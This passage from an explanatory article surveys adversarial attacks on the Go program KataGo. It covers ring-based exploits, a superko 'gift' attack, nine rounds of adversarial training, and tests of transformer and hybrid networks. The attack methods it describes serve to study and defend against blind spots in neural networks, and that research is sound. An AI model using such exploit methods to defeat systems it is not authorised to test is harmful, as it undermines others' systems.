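The last column of the table overstates the computation this attack needed because it includes the earlier training that the adversary built on. Of the total 3,671 processor-days, training the 2023 adversary had already taken 3,378, so adapting it to the May 2024 network took only about 293 more, or 0.7 percent of the computation used to train that network.

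Different adversaries attacked the December and May networks, so KataGo didn't necessarily get worse between them. The training also seems to have limited the attacks. The original adversary won 72 percent of its games when KataGo used ten million visits, while the new one won 56 percent when KataGo used only 65,536.

But search was a weak defence. Sixteen times as much search lowered the new adversary's win rate only from 75 to 56 percent. Tseng and colleagues found that extra search helped all the defended networks much less against their strongest adversaries than it would have against copies of themselves.

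In a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about the study, Wu explained why the examples generalise so poorly. Rings differ in size and number of liberties. They can have a large eye, a small one or none, and the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing a group outside it, and there may be kos or another ring inside the first. Ten such features with two possibilities each would already give 1,024 combinations.

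Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn most kinds reasonably well. Wu thought that too little of this knowledge carries over to rings. An adversary needs only one combination that the network misjudges, and after finding it has little reason to look for others. Wu therefore thought it mattered little which kind of ring a particular adversary used.

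This partly answers the question from the forum. A network seems to learn cyclic groups as many separate cases rather than as the single concept a person uses, and search doesn't reliably make up for the cases it hasn't learned.

### The gift attack

One adversary beat KataGo without using rings. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, and trained against the December 2023 network. FAR AI describes a typical game that looks normal for more than a hundred moves before KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

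The trick depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. Here is a simple version in which Black, the victim, is to move:

```
3  O O X X
2  O O X X
1  . X . X
   A B C D
```

Suppose White's group has one eye elsewhere and will die unless it gets a second. Black can safely connect at C1 or play somewhere else. If Black plays A1 instead, White plays C1 and captures the stones on A1 and B1. Black can't then play B1 to capture the white stone on C1, because that would restore the diagram exactly. Black has to play elsewhere, and White fills B1. A1 is then White's second eye, and the group lives.

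Black's move at A1 is pointless even without superko, since recapturing would only restore the original position. KataGo also has an input plane that marks moves forbidden by superko, but this plane describes only the current position, and B1 isn't forbidden until after White's capture, two moves later.

Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he changed the superko rule, although the rule decided the result. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are nearly always harmless because the moves come in a different order. He suspected that the network had learned from these games to treat the shape as safe. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings, and the attack is much less effective against large searches.

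### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used a fixed set of positions, which Wu and other players extended from time to time. Tseng and colleagues automated this process. They started with the 40-block network from June 2022 and the original adversary, and repeated two steps:

1. They trained the network until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself.
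2. They trained the adversary against the improved network until it won most games at a chosen search level or ran out of its computing budget.

After nine rounds, the network reliably beat the first eight adversaries when it used at least 16 visits. But it rarely won every game against an opponent it had trained on, even though these opponents were weak. The adversary from the ninth round still won 42 percent of its games when the network used 65,536 visits.

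All nine adversaries attacked rings of stones. The attacks differed in the size and location of the ring, and especially in the group inside it. The last adversary tended to use a very small inner group. These differences affected the network's play, though they hardly matter to a person.

The team also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Like the one that found the gift attack, it started from a version that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on FAR AI's site, explains that the adversary first gets the victim to form bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner connects through the other. The joints link up into a long ring with many stones in atari around it, and the victim eventually fills its own last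 liberty instead of making one of the available captures.

This adversary won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not help. The defence had therefore made it harder to attack a network that searches a lot, whereas the original adversary had quickly progressed from beating small searches to beating large ones.

The network also became weaker at ordinary Go. The version from before the nine rounds won 66 percent of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo. Wu had used a much smaller share of ring games to preserve KataGo's normal strength.

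Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computation. They also proposed training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one network, or updating a program while someone is trying to exploit it.

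### A transformer still misjudges rings

The third defence tested whether convolutions cause the problem, as Wu had suspected.

A transformer can move information between distant points in one step. Each point i produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The block then computes

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over every point m on the board. The result, a(i, j), is the attention that point i pays to point j. The new information at i is the average of all the values v, weighted by this attention. D4 can therefore receive information directly from Q16.

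To count liberties, the network still has to identify which stones belong to the same group, and it could learn a method that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer originally developed for images, on games it played against itself. They estimated that it played at the level of top human professionals with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

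Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent against the transformer at 65,536 visits. It tended to make small groups inside the ring and to leave little open space on the board. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11x11. Convolutions therefore can't be the only cause of the problem.

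The result is weaker evidence of how well a transformer could do with more training. This one was trained for 563 processor-days, compared with 41,511 for KataGo's May 2024 network, and it was weaker than a convolutional network given the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would work. They considered self-play the most likely remaining cause, because a program has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same strengths and habits. The experiment didn't test this, since the transformer also learned from self-play.

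### ResTNet mixes the two designs

Ju and colleagues combined convolutions and attention in a network called ResTNet. Its residual blocks handle local shapes, while its transformer blocks connect distant parts of the board. Each of the 361 points keeps its own place when the data pass between the two types of block, so the network preserves the exact positions of the stones.

They first compared different arrangements of six blocks on a nine-by-nine board. Each network trained on a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks. With two seconds per move, the results were as follows, where R is a residual block and T a transformer block:

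| Order of blocks | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 54.6% |
| TTTTTT | 39.9% |
| TRRRRT | 43.9% |
| RRTRRT | 60.8% |

Using only transformer blocks, or starting with one, made the program weaker. Ju and colleagues concluded that the network should process local patterns before combining them across the board. This could also help explain why the pure transformer in Tseng and colleagues' study was relatively weak.

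For the full-size board, they built two ten-block networks, one with only residual blocks and the other in the order RRRTRRTRRT. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server instead of on self-play. Against four small KataGo networks with equal thinking time, the mixed network won 60.9 percent of its games and the residual-only network won 53.6 percent.

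### What the ladder probe measured

Ju and colleagues used probing to test whether these networks had learned to read ladders. They froze each network and trained a small new output to predict whether a group would escape from a ladder. Only the new output could learn from the ladder examples, so its success depended on how much useful information the network already contained.

Half the groups in the data could escape. The correct output was 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture. Ju and colleagues counted an output above 0.5 as a prediction of escape and one below −0.5 as a prediction of capture. They treated anything in between as unknown and marked it wrong. On 166,500 test positions, the convolutional network was right 59.15 percent of the time and ResTNet 80.01 percent.

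Under this rule, a network that knows nothing about ladders can score below 50 percent, because an output that always stayed near zero would score zero, even though random guesses would be right half the time. Suppose a network gives a clear answer in 70 percent of positions and is right in 85 percent of those. Its score is 59.5 percent, but it would score higher if it also guessed in the others. Some of ResTNet's advantage could therefore come from giving clearer answers rather than knowing more about ladders.

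The probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information when it chooses a move. In Wu's earlier experiments, a network that received the correct answer about a ladder as an input still sometimes tried to escape a ladder that worked. A single accuracy figure also combines short ladders with long ones, so it doesn't show whether ResTNet can judge a 48-move ladder.

Still, both networks learned from the same games and had the same number of blocks, so the comparison is good evidence that attention made ladder information easier to extract. In one example, the attention from a possible escaping move focused on the fleeing stones and on the distant stone that would save them. This suggests that attention helps connect the start of a ladder with a ladder breaker, but one example isn't enough to establish this.

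### ResTNet against the original adversary

Ju and colleagues also tested rings from 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo. They first compared each network's ownership prediction for the ring with the final result. Ownership runs from −1 to 1, so the squared error for a point can be as high as 4. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet.

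This is a large improvement, but ResTNet's average error of 1.07 is still high. Predicting zero for every stone would give an error of 1. A network that was completely wrong about 27 percent of the stones and exactly right about the rest would also average 1.07.

They then let the adversary continue from these positions, playing 30 games from each against both networks. It succeeded in 70.44 percent of the 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent of those against ResTNet. Each game started with the ring already on the board, so the test was whether the network could handle it, not whether the adversary could get the network to build one.

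No adversary had trained against ResTNet, so it might be as vulnerable as KataGo's May 2023 network and the vision transformer, or much harder to attack. The original adversary's win rates against those two networks were low at first but rose sharply after further training. The 23.91 percent figure shows only that the mixed design generalises better from human games to this set of rings.

The two transformer studies are therefore compatible. ResTNet learned more about ladders and rings than a similar convolutional network did, while Tseng and colleagues showed that attention alone doesn't stop an adversary from finding rings that a network misjudges.

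### KataGo after the switch to transformers

KataGo continued to train on its blind spots through 2025. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of networks from outside the main run, one privately trained network was about as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, in April 2025, but it may lack some of the newer corrections. The page also lists a network with only six blocks that can compete with many of KataGo's older ten-block networks in normal games. It may be unusually weak with large groups and capturing races, because it is too shallow to take in the whole board.

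The biggest change came in 2026, when KataGo adopted transformers. According to the log of its public training run, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official version to support them. The developers describe them there as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformers joined the main run on August 25, and self-play switched to them soon afterwards. The run's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer with 11 blocks and 768 channels. On September 15 the developers wrote that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

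AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It gives no measurements, and "complicated fights" may not include rings. KataGo's own ratings can't show whether transformers misread rings less often, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may share blind spots and rarely build a large ring.

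KataGo's main protection against ladder mistakes has been the hand-coded input, which doesn't cover ladders that would arise only later in a plan. No change to this input appears in the training log. No one appears to have published a test of whether the new transformers predict these later ladders better. ResTNet's results are a reason to expect some improvement, though its networks were much smaller and learned from human games.

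Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large ring with enough unusual features can still cause the network to misjudge it. The last published attack on an official KataGo network dates from 2024 and won 56 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

No similar attack on the 2026 transformers seems to have been published. As a first test, running the existing adversaries against them would take little compute, but a low win rate would be weak evidence of robustness unless it stayed low after the adversaries had trained against the new networks.
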